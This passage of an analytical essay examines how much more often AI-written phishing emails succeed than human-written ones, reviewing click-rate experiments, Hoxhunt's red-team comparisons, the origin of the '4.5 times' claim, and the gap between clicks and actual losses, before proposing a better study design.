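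The remaining employees got one of two generic emails, either a password-reset notice that people had adapted from earlier training or a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized, AI-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

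Personalized AI email almost tripled the click rate of generic email, whether a person or a model had written the generic text. (The paper gives 10.0% for the personalized emails because it divides by the number sent, while its generic rates use the number delivered.)

Part of that gap may arise because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who might click less often regardless of the email. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, in six groups whose click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged about 6%. Among comparable people, then, personalization raised clicks about 1.8-fold. This is a fairer measure of what personalization added, although the groups were small and the figure is rough.

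The two generic emails did about equally well, which is limited evidence against a large built-in advantage for AI text. The comparison used only one email from each kind of author. GPT-4o's survey invitation and the human-written password warning also appealed to different motives, and a person's survey invitation might have done better or worse than GPT-4o's.

The personalized emails allow a closer comparison of human and AI authorship, because the researcher and the program used similar information and the same invented senders. The human's emails succeeded much more often. With only 99 emails delivered, the true human success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10.4%. One expert wrote all the human emails, so an ordinary fraudster might do worse.

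An attacker could still sensibly choose the AI because it got clicks more cheaply, even though its click rate in this experiment (a) was less than half the researcher's (h). The researcher spent seven minutes on each email and got about two clicks per hour of work. The program spent 45 seconds on each email using a single graphics processor and got about eight clicks an hour, at three cents an email and with almost no labor.

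The click rate for AI emails also differed among recipients, at 12.7% for people with the shortest profiles and 6.3% for those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details, which may have made the emails less convincing.

The researchers consider their click rates a lower bound for AI because they used small models that ran on their own hardware, and because the university had warned its staff to expect phishing. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a trial with a few volunteers. The warning probably reduced clicks on every kind of email, so it matters less for the comparisons than for the rates themselves.

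Heiding and colleagues used stronger models but far fewer people. They recruited 101 participants, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. The control group received a lightly edited version of a real spam email, and 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that people had checked and sometimes corrected.

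With so few people, the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. A formatting error also expanded a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and those 11 had a click rate of 72%. The other 13 had a rate of about 38%. The true click rates for the experts and the AI could therefore differ in either direction, even though the measured rates appear tied.

The AI also had information that a criminal might lack. Participants had given their university and field of work when they signed up, and the program used these to find the right person online. The experts wrote a more general invitation to join a research project that would suit many fields. According to Czybik and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Heiding and others with 112 participants found click rates of up to 44% for GPT-4's emails and up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques.

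### Hoxhunt's contest between AI and people

Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) is the comparison with the most recipients. It compares simulated attacks by AI with those by the company's red team, the staff who act as attackers. The failure rate is the percentage of users who clicked.

| Date | AI | Human red team | AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
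| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | about 10% lower |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | about 24% higher |

Hoxhunt describes this as a 55% improvement in AI's performance relative to humans, but 55 is the difference in percentage points between −31% and 24%.

AI overtook the red team because the red team's messages became less effective. The failure rate among recipients of the red team's messages nearly halved between 2023 and 2025, while the rate for AI's messages fell slightly. If the red team's rate had stayed at 4.2%, AI would have been about a third less effective than the red team in 2025.

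In *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing*, Osterman Research read these absolute rates as a sign that users had become better at spotting phishing. It noted that all the users had been through Hoxhunt's own training, and suggested repeating the study with people trained in other ways. Hoxhunt's users may have grown used to the red team's style in particular, which would give a new kind of email an advantage whether a person or an AI wrote it.

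Hoxhunt considers the absolute rates less informative because its method changed. In 2023, people and ChatGPT each wrote an attack from the same single prompt. In the two later rounds, an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps on its own) sent 70,000 simulated attacks per round and used details such as the recipient's role and country. The later rounds are therefore more comparable with each other than with the first, though Hoxhunt refined the agent between them.

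The agent wrote new attacks and also improved attacks that people had written. The 2.78% success rate combines both, so it partly reflects human ideas that AI edited. Hoxhunt doesn't report a separate rate for each task. It also sells the agent as part of its training product.

Across these experiments, the click rate for AI-written email ranged from about 2% to 54%. Leaving aside Heiding's control group, it ranged from less than half the rate for human-written email to about a quarter higher. The experiments used different recipients, models and human-written emails, so no single value of a can go into the formula.

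### Where "4.5 times" comes from

The widely repeated claim that AI phishing emails are 4.5 times more likely to fool people probably comes from Heiding's small experiment. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* attributes the claim to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, quoting its figures of 54% for AI-automated emails and 12% for "standard attempts". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* makes the same claim.

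Heiding and colleagues found those same rates for automated AI emails and for their control group. Microsoft (2025) cites a November 2024 preprint of their study, listed under Harvard Kennedy School, for another of its claims, that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Microsoft is unlikely to have measured the same two percentages independently.

The source is harder to find in Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), an infographic that gives the difference as a "4.5× increase". The infographic doesn't name the experiment, and its endnote attributes all data to Microsoft's incident-response team "unless otherwise stated". A reader would reasonably conclude that Microsoft had observed the click rates in real attacks on its customers.

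The ratio is 54% divided by 12%, and the 12% represents about three people. The human experts' emails also got 4.5 times as many clicks as the control email, so the ratio shows the advantage of a carefully targeted email over ordinary spam. It does not support PC Gamer's full headline, which says that people fall for AI phishing 4.5 times more often than for "human ones".

### Why clicks are not losses

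A click in a test costs nobody anything. In a real attack the victim must usually do something more, such as type a password, and the criminal must then turn that password into money. For attacks that use a link, success per message in the sense of money lost is

a = (chance of delivery) × (chance of a click) × (chance that a click leads to a loss)

Click experiments mostly measure how often people click on emails that reach them. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through, so their click rates don't account for real attacks that a filter would stop. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails, but it might block many more from criminals who send from known bad addresses.

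Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the last term. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure in the literature, so they used one from marketing, the share of website visitors who buy something. The median was 2.35%, and industry averages ranged from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. With a click rate of 54%, that range implies that 0.3% to 4.3% of recipients would lose money. The researchers caution that the rate for crime could differ from these.

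The last term can also differ between two emails and reverse their ranking. The personalized emails at TU Braunschweig were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, while the human-written generic email was a password warning. People who click on a password warning expect to enter a password, but those who click on a conference invitation may leave when the page asks for one. If 5% of those who clicked on the personalized emails and 15% of those who clicked on the generic one gave up their passwords, the personalized emails would yield 0.5% and the generic one 0.6%, even though the personalized emails got far more clicks.

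Some frauds involve no click. A BEC message may ask only for a reply, a gift card or a change of bank details, so an experiment that tracks clicks can't measure its success.

A phishing email's success also depends on safeguards after the click. An employer that requires a second proof of identity at login can make many stolen passwords useless, whether a person or an AI wrote the email that obtained them.

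### Attack totals and reported losses

If AI made phishing much more effective, the effect might appear in national or global totals. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) recorded 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, up slightly from 3.76 million in 2024. The count rose by 10% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to 1,069,681. June 2026 had the highest monthly total since April 2023, but April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, had 40% more attacks than June 2026.

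We can't work out a from these figures, because APWG counts distinct phishing sites. One site can serve ten emails or a million, and the count doesn't include how many people entered their passwords there. Between November and December 2025, the share of phishing with signs of AI in Hoxhunt's samples rose from 4% to 56%, while APWG's total rose by only 3%. We would expect this if criminals had changed how they made their emails but kept using about as many sites, whether the new emails worked better, worse or equally well.

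Loss figures are more closely tied to whether messages succeed, but even more factors affect them. APWG, citing the FBI, puts reported US losses from business email compromise (BEC) at $2.8 billion in 2024 and more than $3 billion in 2025. Reported losses could have risen because criminals sent more messages, asked for more money or succeeded more often. Victims could also have reported a larger part of their losses to the FBI, since many go unreported.

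The number of attacks and the sums they request can change quickly. APWG reports that BEC attacks requesting a wire transfer rose by 88% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the average request rose by 45% to $61,732. If the same fraction of targets had paid the full amount in both quarters, losses from these attacks would have grown 2.7-fold even though messages succeeded no more often. Much of the growth in attacks came from one group, Scripted Sparrow, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching. Fortra, which supplied the figures, had earlier estimated that the group sent as many as 6 million emails a month.

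Totals would be more useful if somebody knew the number of victims per message in each month. Dividing the formula for victims by N gives

overall success rate = h + s(a − h)

If a were three times h, a rise in s from 4% to 56% would nearly double the overall success rate, from 1.08h to 2.12h, which would be hard to miss. But this assumes that a and h stayed the same, which is doubtful in December, when people expect parcels and gift offers. Detecting the change would also require counts of both messages and victims, which neither APWG's attack totals nor the FBI's loss figures provide.

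### A study that would measure success

To estimate a, researchers would need to link each message's probable author to what happened after the message was sent. An email-security company could start with a random sample of the malicious mail sent to its customers, including the mail it blocks. A sample of only delivered mail would miss differences in how often AI-written and human-written messages get past filters.

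For each message, the company would record whether it reached the inbox, whether the recipient clicked or replied, and whether anybody entered a password. It would then check over several months whether a criminal used the account or received a payment. That last step needs help from employers and banks, because a filter company doesn't normally see payments.

Separately, analysts who don't know the outcomes would run a detector on the text. Its mistakes would make the difference in success rates look smaller. Suppose AI wrote half of the messages, and that 0.3% of AI-written messages succeed (a) compared with 0.1% of human-written ones (h). If the detector catches 80% of AI-written messages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones, AI will have written 98% of the flagged messages and 17% of the unflagged ones. The flagged messages would succeed about 0.29% of the time and the unflagged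 ones about 0.13%, so AI-written messages would appear 2.2 times as successful as human-written ones instead of three times.

Researchers could correct for this by solving two equations for a and h, since each group's success rate is a mixture of the two in known proportions. The correction fails if the detector's mistakes are related to whether an email succeeds. For example, if the detector wrongly flags the most polished human emails, and those also fool the most people, the estimate of a will be too high.

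If h is 0.1% and a is 0.15%, the study would need about 78,000 messages of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with perfect labels. This number assumes that the messages are independent, so the sample should include hundreds of campaigns. The analysis should compare campaigns of the same type, sent in the same months to similar recipients.

Even then, a difference between a and h would not show how AI affects the success of the criminals who use it. Suppose skilled scammers send half of all phishing messages and succeed with 0.15% of them, while clumsy scammers send the other half and succeed with 0.05%. If only the clumsy scammers adopt AI, and their success rate rises to 0.08% as a result, victims per million messages rise from 1,000 to 1,150. But a is then 0.08% and h is 0.15%, so AI-written messages look about half as effective as human-written ones, even though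 AI helped everyone who used it.

A randomized experiment can separate the effect of an email's wording from the effect of the attacker behind it. Researchers could take several hundred real phishing emails from before ChatGPT, have a model rewrite each one with the same story and request, and send the two versions to randomly chosen employees during phishing training. Toth and colleagues have already made AI versions of 3,300 real emails, which could supply some of the pairs. Using many pairs would avoid the problem at TU Braunschweig, where researchers compared generic emails using only one message of each kind.

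Such an experiment would give a good estimate of how rewriting affects clicks, but it couldn't ethically continue until somebody lost money. Estimating the effect on losses would require the linked records of real attacks.
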